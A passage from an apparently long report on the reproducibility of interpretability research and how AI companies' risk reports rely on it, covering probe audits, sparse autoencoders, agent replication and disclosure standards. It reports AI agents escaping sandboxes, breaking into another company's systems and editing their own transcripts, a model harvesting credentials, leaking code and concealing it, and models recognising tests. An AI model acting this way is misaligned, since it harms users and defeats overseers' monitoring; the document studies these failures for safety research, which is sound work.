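The experiments in the earlier sections mostly changed one thing at a time, such as the baseline, the library or the number format. Someone who repeats a published study often changes several things at once without meaning to, and then has to work out which of them explains any difference in the results. This can be hard even for tiny networks where every weight can be inspected. In one such case, two teams published conflicting explanations, which a third study reconciled.

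### Two explanations of one small network

The networks in this dispute learn to combine permutations, which are reorderings of a fixed number of items. If one permutation turns 1234 into 3214 and the next reverses the order, the combined result is 4123. The 120 permutations of five items form a mathematical group. Each network has a single hidden layer, takes two of these permutations as input, and must output the permutation equivalent to applying one after the other. There are only 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers can test them all.

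*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that these networks combine permutations by multiplying matrices. Each permutation has a matrix, or table of numbers, and multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of their combination. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. To score a candidate answer, it multiplies the product by the inverse of the candidate's matrix and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This total, the trace, is highest for the right answer.

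As evidence, they reported that in a network trained on five items, the traces from two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Keeping only that part of the scores reduced the test loss, a measure of error, by 70%. They also reported finding the matrices in the network's weights and their products in its hidden layer. Removing the parts that were essential under their theory destroyed the network's performance.

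In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained their own networks with an identical set-up and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that almost every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, depending on which coset a permutation belonged to. One example of a coset is the set of all permutations that move item 1 to position 5.

One such neuron tests whether the combined permutation moves item 1 to position 5. The first permutation moves item 1 to an intermediate position, and the second moves the item in one of the intermediate positions to position 5. The neuron assigns the five intermediate positions the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It takes the number for the position where item 1 went and subtracts the number for the position that leads to position 5. If the result isn't zero, the positions don't match, and every answer with item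 1 in position 5 is wrong. Testing all 25 combinations of item and position is enough to identify the right answer.

Stander and colleagues could not find the matrices in the weights or the multiplication in the hidden layer, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They did find that the output scores followed the traces, but their own theory also predicts this, so it is not evidence for one theory over the other. For the set of matrices that mattered most, the trace is the number of positions where the candidate matches the right answer, minus one. If the right answer is 41235, it scores 4, while 14235 matches in three positions and scores 2. Counting the cosets that the two permutations share means counting the same matching positions.

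They also tested their coset theory by altering 128 networks. Reversing the sign of both inputs' contributions left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to zero. Swapping the two inputs' weights reduced it to 1%. The theory had predicted all of these results.

### How the neurons combine

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these alterations on a network for which they knew the coset theory could not hold. The results went in the same direction, so passing the tests was only weak evidence for the theory.

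They concluded that both earlier studies had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. For example, suppose that there are three items, that the middle positions have the numbers 2, 0 and −2, and that both input permutations leave everything in place. A separate neuron tests each combination of an item and a final position. It takes the number for the middle position that leads to that final position, subtracts the number for the middle position where the item went, and replaces a negative result with zero. A positive result penalizes every answer that puts that item in that final position.

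The right answer leaves all three items in place and gets no penalty, because each subtraction gives zero. An answer that swaps items 1 and 2 gets 0 − 2 for item 1, which becomes zero, and 2 − 0 for item 2, so it has a penalty of 2 and loses. If the neuron testing for item 2 in position 1 instead uses the numbers in the opposite order (−2, 0 and 2), it gets −2 − 0, which becomes zero. The wrong answer then ties with the right one, even though each neuron still fits the coset description.

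Wu and colleagues found that the neurons in many networks form complete sets that share the same numbers. For inputs $x$ and $y$, one set gives a candidate answer $z$ the score

$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'\in\mathcal{B}} b^\top\rho(z)\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[b^\top\rho(x)\,a - a^\top\rho(y)\,b'\big]$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the matrix for $x$, $\mathcal{B}$ is a set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange, and $a$ is a vector that supplies the shared numbers. With five items, $\mathcal{B}$ can have five vectors, which gives 25 neurons. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions, the one based on matrices and the one based on cosets.

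Their account also explains why the networks in the first study, by Chughtai and colleagues, learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. A complete set of neurons needs at least 25 members for the first and 100 for the second, so the first is easier to fit into a small network.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs about accuracy. A program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how much higher the right answer scores than any other. It then finds an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the right answer's lead is larger than that limit, the real network must be right. Across 100 networks, proofs based on the new explanation guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%, compared with 0% for the coset explanation, and took about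 a third as long as trying every input.

That average combines networks with a guarantee near 100% and networks with no guarantee. In many of the networks without one, the neurons did not share the same numbers or some combinations were missing. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks. They also warn against reading too much into the zero for cosets, because their way of turning that explanation into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

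Lan and colleagues say methodological inconsistencies made the first two studies incomparable. All three studies used the same task and architecture, so the difference that mattered was in the analysis. Chughtai and colleagues broke the weights down into matrix entries, while Stander and colleagues sorted the neurons' values by coset, and each approach revealed a different real pattern. Both teams then inferred a complete algorithm from a pattern in single neurons, but their tests could not rule out other ways of combining those neurons. Because the two teams used different methods of analysis, their dispute is not a case of implementation variance.

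### Repeating probe studies

A probe is much simpler than a circuit, so repeating a probe study should be easier. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained probes to detect harmful content from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the only model they tested. The probes had F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are actually harmful with the share of harmful examples caught. Khatri and Dun Li Chan followed with *Do all LLMs know when they're being harmful?* (2026), a reproducibility study of such probes across model families.

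Testing another model family usually requires training a new probe, because the same direction in two models' activations can mean different things. If the new probe does badly, the claim may apply only to the original model. The original measurement could still be correct, so a reproduction study has to report its rerun on the original model separately from its results on new models.

Even an exact rerun takes planning. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its notebooks fix the random seeds, data splits, inputs, decoding and software environment so that they return the same results. Each random step has its own seed, so running the notebook cells in a different order doesn't change the data splits.

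It was easy to make mistakes when splitting the data for cross-validation, in which a researcher divides the examples into parts, trains on all but one and tests on the remaining part. Related examples must stay in the same part, or the test will contain near-copies of the training data. Python's built-in `hash()` function can label these groups, but it can give the same text a different number each time the program starts, which would change the split and therefore the scores. The project numbered its groups in sorted order instead. With these precautions, a rerun reproduces every reported number except the scores from a judge.

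Mitra (2026) reported in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* that stored probes for Mistral and Llama no longer came within two percentage points of their published results under newer library versions, but that retraining the probes recovered those results. In November 2026, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported, so they don't establish that the software caused the change.

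A successful rerun may also leave the original interpretation untested. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, point out that a probe can recognize harmful requests without predicting how the model will respond. Suppose a model receives 100 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and responds unsafely to half of the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones. A probe that only recognizes harmful requests will give every harmful request the same score, whether or not the response was safe, and every harmless request a lower one. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random unsafe response above a random safe one (with ties counting as half), will be 0.83. Among the harmful requests alone it will be 0.5, no better than guessing.

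Li and colleagues audited probes on four model families and found that a probe's apparent advantage depended on the comparison method and the evaluation protocol. In a later study, they trained a probe that read only the prompt and reached an AUROC of 0.983 on Llama. Among harmful requests, the probe also separated safe from unsafe responses, which a detector of harmful requests could not do. Rerunning the first kind of evaluation would give the 0.83 in the example every time without showing the difference.

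### Sparse autoencoders on another model

When a company publishes interpretability results on a model that outsiders can't inspect, other researchers have to test the claims on a different model. In 2024, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet and reported that many were interpretable and that changing them steered the model. For example, when researchers set a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum value, the model's advice for getting to a nearby shop changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

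Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to replicate the main results with publicly available autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They extracted features and steered the model with them, but the steering was fragile and depended on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. They also had difficulty telling apart features with similar themes.

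This fragility makes it harder to verify feature labels as well as to control the model. A second language model writes each label by reading passages that activate the feature and describing what they have in common. Researchers then use steering to check the label. If steering the "transit infrastructure" feature makes the model mention bridges at one strength but not at another, a single successful demonstration is weak support for the label.

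Ronge and colleagues' results are evidence against the broad claim that features found with an autoencoder can generally control a model, but they can't show that Anthropic's original results were wrong. The study changed both the model and the autoencoder, and Ronge and colleagues had to assume that similar models develop similar features. If a feature steers Claude reliably but Llama poorly, the cause could be a difference between the models, a worse autoencoder or a poorly chosen steering strength.

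A related experiment by Lindsey at Anthropic tests whether a model can detect changes to its own activations. Researchers add a vector that represents a concept and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a negative result on an open model and suggests that the most likely explanation is something about Anthropic's training. But it also cites work that found signs of the effect in open models by measuring shifts in the scores of possible answers, which is a softer measure than the answers themselves. The negative result could therefore come from the model or from the stricter measure.

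*Introspection or entropy?* adds a control to the experiment. It injects one concept, such as oceans, and asks the model about another, such as masquerades. The open models answered yes at statistically indistinguishable rates whether or not the concepts matched. A replication that counted only correct detections could look successful even though the model would have answered yes just as often to an unrelated concept.

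### Reproduction by AI agents

AI agents could make it practical to replicate papers routinely. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 100 machine-learning papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. For each paper, they set a computing budget and chose one number supporting the central claim, which the agent had to reproduce within a set tolerance. One paper's target was an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. A separate language model examined the logs and outputs to check that the agent had run the experiment.

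| Released with the paper | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and model weights | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code but no weights | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| No code | 33 | 5 (15%) |

Across all four agents, 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. Most of the failures seem to be due more to the agents than to the papers. Unsuccessful attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, and in 63 attempts the agent implemented the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. None of the four was among the strongest models of late 2026, so better agents would probably reproduce more findings.

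Agents do much better when someone has already confirmed that the code works. Salunkhe and colleagues note that recent models have nearly perfect scores on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to rerun code from papers known to be reproducible. They also cite a 2019 project in which Edward Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without using the original code. The agents' 15% is much lower, but the papers and standards for success were different.

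*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated system of the same name on interpretability research. The system has a library of 32 methods for analysing models and checking the results. It repeated experiments from 16 existing papers, and human experts and a language model independently graded the attempts. It carried out experiments more reliably than Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and the general system AI-Scientist. The grades compare how well the systems run experiments, so they don't show what share of interpretability findings hold up.

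Mechanist also has a verification step that tests whether a conclusion holds when the method, dataset or model changes. This could be more useful than repeating the original experiment, because it might reveal that a result depends on one setting. An agent graded only on agreement with the published conclusion is not rewarded for finding such problems. In 2023, such an agent would have received full marks for concluding that the small networks multiply matrices. It might also have reproduced the answer from its training data.

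### Why a failure rarely identifies its cause

Because the agents' success rates are low, one failed attempt is only weak evidence that a paper is wrong. Suppose that one paper in ten reports a wrong number, and that an agent reproduces 45% of the correct numbers and 5% of the wrong ones. Its overall success rate is then 41%, the same as the best agent's when everything was available. A failure raises the chance that the paper is wrong from 10% to only 16%. If a skilled team reproduces 90% of the correct numbers and the same 5% of the wrong ones, a failure by that team raises the chance to 51%, but it still doesn't identify the mistake.

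*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a replication team, accepts that a replication is as open to doubt as the original paper. The team would implement the method from scratch, contact the original researchers if the method didn't work, and try to find the reason. If the team couldn't find one, it would publish what it had tried and say that the implications were unclear.

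The cause of differing results is easier to find when researchers keep the object of study fixed and change one setting at a time. Miller and colleagues did this with the IOI circuit, so they could link its changing scores to the choice of edges, replacement activations and token positions. This comparison may be impossible with a new model or an incomplete codebase.

Lan and colleagues describe Second Look Research as an effort to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research. During a summer fellowship in 2026, its researchers ran into incomplete code, settings that differed from those in the paper, and studies with no public code. Some replications succeeded. For example, they found that the results of Google's experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning still held for newer models such as GPT-5.5. That result supports a claim about models' behaviour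 but doesn't test a circuit, an attribution method or a sparse autoencoder.

Published replications can't give a reliable success rate for the field, partly because successes are easy to leave unpublished. *Principles for Meta-Science* predicts that most replications will find that everything works, with only a few very minor issues, which leaves researchers little to write a paper about. Lan and colleagues note that replications and negative results often stay in forum threads, chat servers and private messages. The choice of papers also biases the rate, since the replication plan prioritizes influential papers and those that seem unlikely to hold up.

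A successful reproduction is also weaker evidence for a finding when the second team uses the first team's code, because a rerun repeats any errors in it, such as those in Mitra's evaluation code. Reimplementing the method from the published description can expose such errors if the description is complete enough to follow.

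## How safety documents use interpretability evidence

Anyone who doubts a published circuit in GPT-2 small can download the model and search for the circuit again. Outsiders can't do this with the most capable models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep the weights private, so they depend on what the companies publish. A system card describes a model's tests and behaviour at release. A risk report, much like a safety case, argues that a company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

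### What the documents claim

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, searched the memory of running programs for passwords and other credentials in some episodes, and in one it posted confidential code publicly against the user's wishes. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of findings from the model's system card, reports that Anthropic examined these episodes with two interpretability methods: dictionary learning, which breaks activations into features, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and activation verbalizers, which translate activations into ordinary language. Both methods pointed to concealment and strategic manipulation.

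This evidence supports the claim that the model was hiding something and hadn't just made a mistake. It adds little to the case that the behaviour was harmful, because the logs already show that. To repeat the measurement, an outsider would need Claude's weights, the trained dictionary, the layer it reads and the evidence behind each feature's label, none of which can be worked out from the names of the two methods.

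The central claims in Anthropic's risk reports are about what the company didn't find. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) and its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 both contain the finding "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals". Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "unlikely given our alignment assessment", and uses this as one of four supports for a broader claim that such misalignment is "very unlikely". The other three are experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and an analysis of how Anthropic trained the models in question.

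An alignment assessment can combine behavioural tests with interpretability, so a claim about the whole assessment doesn't show how much the assessment relies on interpretability. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, raised the general problem in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It found the relative importance of the evidence unclear and asked Anthropic which results would change the conclusion if they were wrong. METR's own summary of the public evidence has seven categories, including capability tests, an alignment audit and the observed behaviour of deployed models. Interpretability isn't one of them, although an audit may include some.

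A third use is monitoring. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely and toward work that could help safety within about 18 months. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. The team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Each time such a monitor flags nothing, it produces another null result that nobody is likely to examine.

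### Why null findings are more fragile

A patching hook that never runs gives the same result as a component that does nothing. The effect of such silent failures on a safety claim is easy to calculate. Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous goal. A working test detects it in 90% of those models and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. Now add some chance that the code is broken in a way that makes the test find nothing, whatever the model is like:

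| Chance that the test is silently broken | Chance of a dangerous goal after a positive finding | Chance of a dangerous goal after a null finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 67% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 67% | 5.9% |

The middle column stays the same because a broken test of this kind can't produce a positive finding. The same fault makes a null finding much less reassuring.

Other faults create false positives. In the DeepLIFT comparison, an unregistered layer made a weak DNA motif look important when it had almost no role according to the corrected scores. But a positive finding gives researchers something to check. If a concealment feature is active, they can read the transcript, suppress the feature and see whether the behaviour changes. After a null finding, they have no particular feature or episode to examine. A company preparing a release would also like to see a null finding,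 so its staff may have less reason to look for a bug.

A transcript search at Anthropic produced a false null of this sort in 2026, though it didn't involve interpretability. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents of unauthorized access to real systems and disclosed them in July. But the AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts had missed a set. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident.

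Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This null result is much stronger than the first, partly because the search covered more and partly because it recovered the known incidents. Such a test on known cases, called a positive control, shows that the search isn't completely broken, but it can't show that the search would catch an incident unlike those four.

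*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report of that name, describes another failure outside interpretability, a gap in a classifier that Anthropic did not notice for eleven months. Disclosing it led the company to rate one category of chemical and biological risk as more severe, although still "low". The case shows that a fault in a safety tool can go unnoticed for most of a year even at a company that is looking for such faults, and that finding it can change a published rating.

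Interpretability tools can also miss things because of their settings. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads out concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. It uses Jacobians, which are tables of gradients that describe how small changes in a layer's activations would affect later computation. The lens averages these tables over many token positions, weighting each position equally. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. Suppose nine positions each contribute 1 to the reading for some concept and a tenth contributes −9. The average is zero, and the concept disappears from the readout.

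The J++ lens, a revised version of an earlier lens, sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each and learns how to weight them, mostly by discarding the bad clusters. It also uses layer-wise relevance propagation in the backward pass and filters out spurious words. In its developers' tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. An auditor who failed to find a concept with the original lens could therefore find it with the new one.

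Ayonrinde and Lindsey present this work as preliminary, but they disclose far more about it than an outsider could learn about a measurement on Claude. They released their code, their fitted lenses, and an online demonstration on an open model, Qwen3.6-27B. Outsiders can use these to check how the method behaves, but not to check a result that Anthropic got on a private model.

### Retraining the autoencoder

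The concealment finding for Mythos Preview relied on dictionary learning, and a sparse autoencoder's features can change with the random seed used to train it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists this instability among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders.

The 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found, mentioned in the first section, came from autoencoders with about 131,000 features for part of Llama 3 8B. They also found that the popular TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, was less stable than an older design.

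Song and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic. They paired the features of two autoencoders and measured the pairs' average similarity, where 1 means identical. With suitable design choices, TopK autoencoders scored 0.80. The two results are closer than they look because this one is an average and the earlier one is a count. If 60% of the pairs were identical and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but a count of close matches would give only 60%.

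Seed dependence differs from implementation variance, but it has similar consequences for someone reading a system card, and again they are worse for null findings. A feature that appears in only one of two dictionaries can still track something real in the model. If it is active when the model hides its actions and inactive otherwise, its absence from the second dictionary doesn't invalidate that evidence. The second dictionary may have divided the same information differently, with one feature for hiding files and another for misleading the user.

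Suppose an auditor searches one dictionary for a feature representing a secret goal and finds none. If a dictionary had a 30% chance of containing that feature, the search would miss it 70% of the time even when the model represented the goal. Searching five dictionaries trained with different seeds would reduce the chance of missing it to 17%, if their gaps were independent. The real figure for any one concept could be very different, since 30% is an average over all features and prominent concepts may turn up more consistently. A null finding from a single dictionary is hard to interpret without some measure of how consistently dictionaries contain the feature.

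### What outside reviewers can check

Outside reviewers see more than the public does. For its 2025 review, METR received the unredacted risk report, an internal critique and sample data from alignment assessments. Anthropic's staff also answered further questions in writing and in interviews. One question was how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors. The final review listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 and 6 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low.

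This process is good at finding gaps in an argument. For instance, METR noticed that Anthropic had treated the ease of jailbreaking a model as evidence about its ability to carry out complex tasks, which is a separate matter. But a reviewer working from documents and interviews has little chance of discovering that a hook was attached to the wrong layer or that a library's default had changed, because finding such faults usually requires running the code.

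METR's October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), drew on less evidence. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and the conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's checks. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training.

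They also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. A null finding is informative only if the methods can detect the problem. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than someone reading only that version would conclude.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the most important claims come with the least disclosure. They use the release of Claude Mythos Preview as an example because they considered it the most cooperative disclosure they could observe. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside institutes published evaluations, but key parts of the risk assessment remained redacted and outsiders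 still couldn't reproduce the safety claims.

Redactions may not be the main obstacle, however. METR saw everything that Anthropic had removed from the 2025 report and judged the redactions reasonable on balance. They covered topics such as training methods and data filtering, and METR thought that only a few mattered to its assessment. An unredacted document could still omit the details needed to repeat an interpretability result, because nobody thought to write them down.

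The proposals for better disclosure have a similar gap. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend three tiers of disclosure and list the materials, such as the prompts, scoring rubric and model version, needed to check five common types of safety claim. None of the five is an interpretability claim, and the lists omit the layer, token position and number format, all of which can change an interpretability result.

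Even researchers who publish their code can lose details of their experiments. Li and colleagues released the code and data for their audit of safety probes, but the exact mixture and versions of the datasets used in the archived runs are no longer available. A company that wrote a system card under deadline and kept its code private could easily lose more of this information.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. More disclosure wouldn't solve this problem. For a claim such as "no dangerous coherent misaligned goals", a reader who had all of Anthropic's code would still have to decide which measurement, at what value, would show the claim to be false.

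### How much the other evidence helps

For now, a company would be largely right to reply that errors in interpretability matter little because its conclusion has other support. The August report also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that various safeguards would probably limit the harm. The argument from limited capabilities, which METR's reviewers mainly relied on, would be unaffected even if every interpretability result behind the report were wrong. Some of the evidence also comes from outside Anthropic. For its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) used its own measurements of how long a software task the model can complete.

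Some investigations use no interpretability evidence. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched METR's 91-page report on the breach and OpenAI's 51-page account for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of these words in either. The word count is informal, but it suggests that interpretability results influenced neither account.

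The investigators relied instead on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. METR found that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts and, in roughly 7% of those it evaluated, had succeeded in some places on a small scale. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Measurements of the model's activations would have been valuable because the agents were less able to edit them, but the measurements might not have been informative. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting over long periods in complex environments.

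Several lines of evidence provide less protection if one fault can affect them all. Suppose that each of two tests misses a dangerous goal 20% of the time. If they fail independently, both miss it 4% of the time, and a third test would reduce that to 0.8%. But if half of each test's misses come from a single fault that disables all the tests together, two tests both miss the goal 11% of the time, and a third reduces this only to 10%.

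In one set of archived prompts from Li and colleagues' audit, the item numbers were correlated with the labels, so a method could have scored well by using the numbers. Every probe and judge model tested on those prompts was exposed to this clue, so agreement between them would not have revealed the problem. The researchers corrected the numbering in their later study.

The labels can also share errors. Many evaluations use one language model to judge whether another's response was safe, and researchers then train or score probes on those judgements. On a test of whether models give in to pressure from the user, two general-purpose judges agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa of 0.80), but a specialized safety classifier agreed with them much less (kappas of 0.24 and 0.28). A company that used only the first two judges would see strong agreement and might not suspect that the definition of an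 unsafe response was in doubt. If it then trained a probe on their labels, the probe would seem to confirm the behavioural result.

Another shared weakness, which Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations, is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well because it knows it is being tested, its behaviour is misleading. Activations recorded during that test come from the same unusual situation, so an inactive deception feature may also be weak evidence about ordinary use. Interpretability could help by detecting when a model recognizes a test, but only if researchers look for this and the tool works.

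Methods that are more independent of one another sometimes disagree. Li and colleagues intervened on activations in three ways to test whether the activations affect a model's behaviour. They pushed activations along a probe's direction, estimated patching effects with gradients, and searched for a single direction that could be swapped between runs. They required the effect rankings from each pair of methods to have a correlation of at least 0.6. None of the four model families met this requirement. Readers of a system card that reported only one of these methods would not learn of the disagreement.

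Future safety documents will probably rely more on interpretability. In 2025, METR objected that Claude Opus 4 might do significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared in its written reasoning and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as a reason to develop monitors that read activations directly. As models improve, limited capabilities and written reasoning both become weaker grounds for concluding that a model is safe. That conclusion would then depend more on finding no sign of misalignment in the model's activations.

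No release decision is known to have depended on implementation variance. Outsiders probably couldn't tell if one had, because they would need to see the same measurement repeated with different settings or independently written code.

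## Replication standards for claims in safety cases

To repeat a company's interpretability measurement, an outsider needs to know exactly how the company made it. To trust a null finding, the outsider also needs to know what the test would have detected. Researchers have proposed checklists, stability thresholds and disclosure rules that each cover part of this, and the failures described in the earlier sections can be used to test these proposals.

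### What an attribution study should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. Three items define the question: which model output the scores explain, what counts as a feature, and what baseline the author used. Four define the method: how the author represents a missing feature, the path and number of steps, the axioms the method satisfies, and the approximation error and random seeds. The other three cover the evidence: a sanity check such as scrambling the model's weights, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known failure modes that could apply.

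One of the two worked examples uses integrated gradients to explain an image classifier's raw score for the predicted class. The baseline is a blurred copy of the image, and the calculation takes 200 steps, with an error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps. The whole report fits in one paragraph, so it takes little effort to write.

The example doesn't name the library, its version, the scheme for placing the 200 steps, or the number format, and none of the ten items requires them. The checklist can therefore miss faults like the unregistered layer in the DNA comparison. A biologist whose code had that fault could have filled in every item truthfully. Scrambling the weights would have changed the faulty scores too, so the sanity check would probably have passed. The convergence delta did expose the fault, but the checklist covers which axioms a method satisfies in theory, not whether the computed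 scores satisfy them.

The checklist also leaves out circuits, patching and probes. A version for those methods would have to include the layer, the token position and the replacement activation.

### Who gets to see the details

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, to require an inventory of the safety claims in any paper about a frontier model. For each claim, the authors would state which version of the model they tested, in what environment, with which other components running, and how uncertain the result is. They would then put the claim in one of three tiers:

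| Tier | Who can examine the materials | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | A full empirical conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Nobody outside, because even confidential review isn't feasible | Background only, and never a decision to release |

A hypothetical submission contains two claims. The first is that a model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 internal test prompts. This claim goes in the controlled tier, so a panel would receive the prompts and the scoring rules. The second is that incidents didn't increase over 90 days of use. This claim is restricted, so it can appear in the paper as context but can't help justify a release.

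The tiers are a good answer to the objection that companies must keep some things secret, because a company can withhold everything if it claims less. Companies also have less reason to be secretive about interpretability results than about tests of dangerous knowledge. A patching script and a list of settings usually reveal much less than the model's weights. Outsiders could run the script on an open model to look for bugs, and only the final measurement would need the private weights.

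The proposal covers only papers submitted to the conference, while the most important claims appear in risk reports and system cards that companies publish themselves. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies still want the legitimacy of peer review for their most significant technical work. Even if that is true, a company could submit that work and keep the claim about risk in its own report. The tiers would apply to those reports only if regulators, outside evaluators or the companies themselves adopted them.

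The confidential panel would start small, with five to seven reviewers and at most five papers a cycle. Disclosure only helps find bugs if someone runs the code.

### When a stable result is still wrong

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat a circuit search on at least 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and report how much the circuits overlap. The tentative minimum is a mean Jaccard index of 0.8, but researchers could still publish a circuit that falls below it if they add a caveat.

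This threshold is demanding. Two circuits of 20 edges each must share at least 18 of them to score above 0.8, and two circuits of equal size with fewer than ten edges must be identical. The circuits in the study that proposed the threshold averaged 0.561. This doesn't count against the threshold, because readers ought to know when a new sample of prompts would change many of the edges.

More seriously, a faulty search can pass. If a hook is on the wrong layer, the search may return the same wrong circuit from all 100 samples and score a perfect 1. Méloux and colleagues ask for the circuit's error rate as well, which would expose a circuit that fails to reproduce the behaviour. They also ask researchers to vary the settings and disclose when a mechanism appears under only some of them.

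For a safety claim, I would expect the overlap of whole circuits to matter less than the record of one component.

Suppose the published circuit omits an attention head that appears in 30 of the 100 bootstrap circuits. It is then unsafe to claim that the head plays no part, however much the circuits overlap on average.

### Pass marks for safety probes

Li and colleagues fixed pass marks for a set of tests, which they call gates, in April 2026, before the final runs of their probe audit. There are eleven gates. Eight concern prediction and two concern causal claims. The last reports how far a deliberate attack on the activations lowers the probe's performance and has no pass mark. Six of the prediction gates have numerical thresholds, mostly for the AUROC:

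| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Retrain the probe on shuffled labels | AUROC within 0.05 of 0.5 |
| Compare it with a classifier that sees only the input embeddings | Probe better by at least 10 points |
| Reword the prompts | AUROC falls by less than 15 points |
| Test on kinds of harm left out of training | AUROC at least 0.75 |
| Test on real users' conversations | AUROC at least 0.70 |
| Match the examples by length | AUROC within 5 points of the unmatched result |

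The other two prediction gates check the training data and the choice of layer. The data gate is there because a program that should have loaded pairs of examples once returned placeholder text, and a probe could get a perfect score by recognizing the placeholder. The length gate matters because in one scenario the length of Llama's response predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.728 for the probe-based score.

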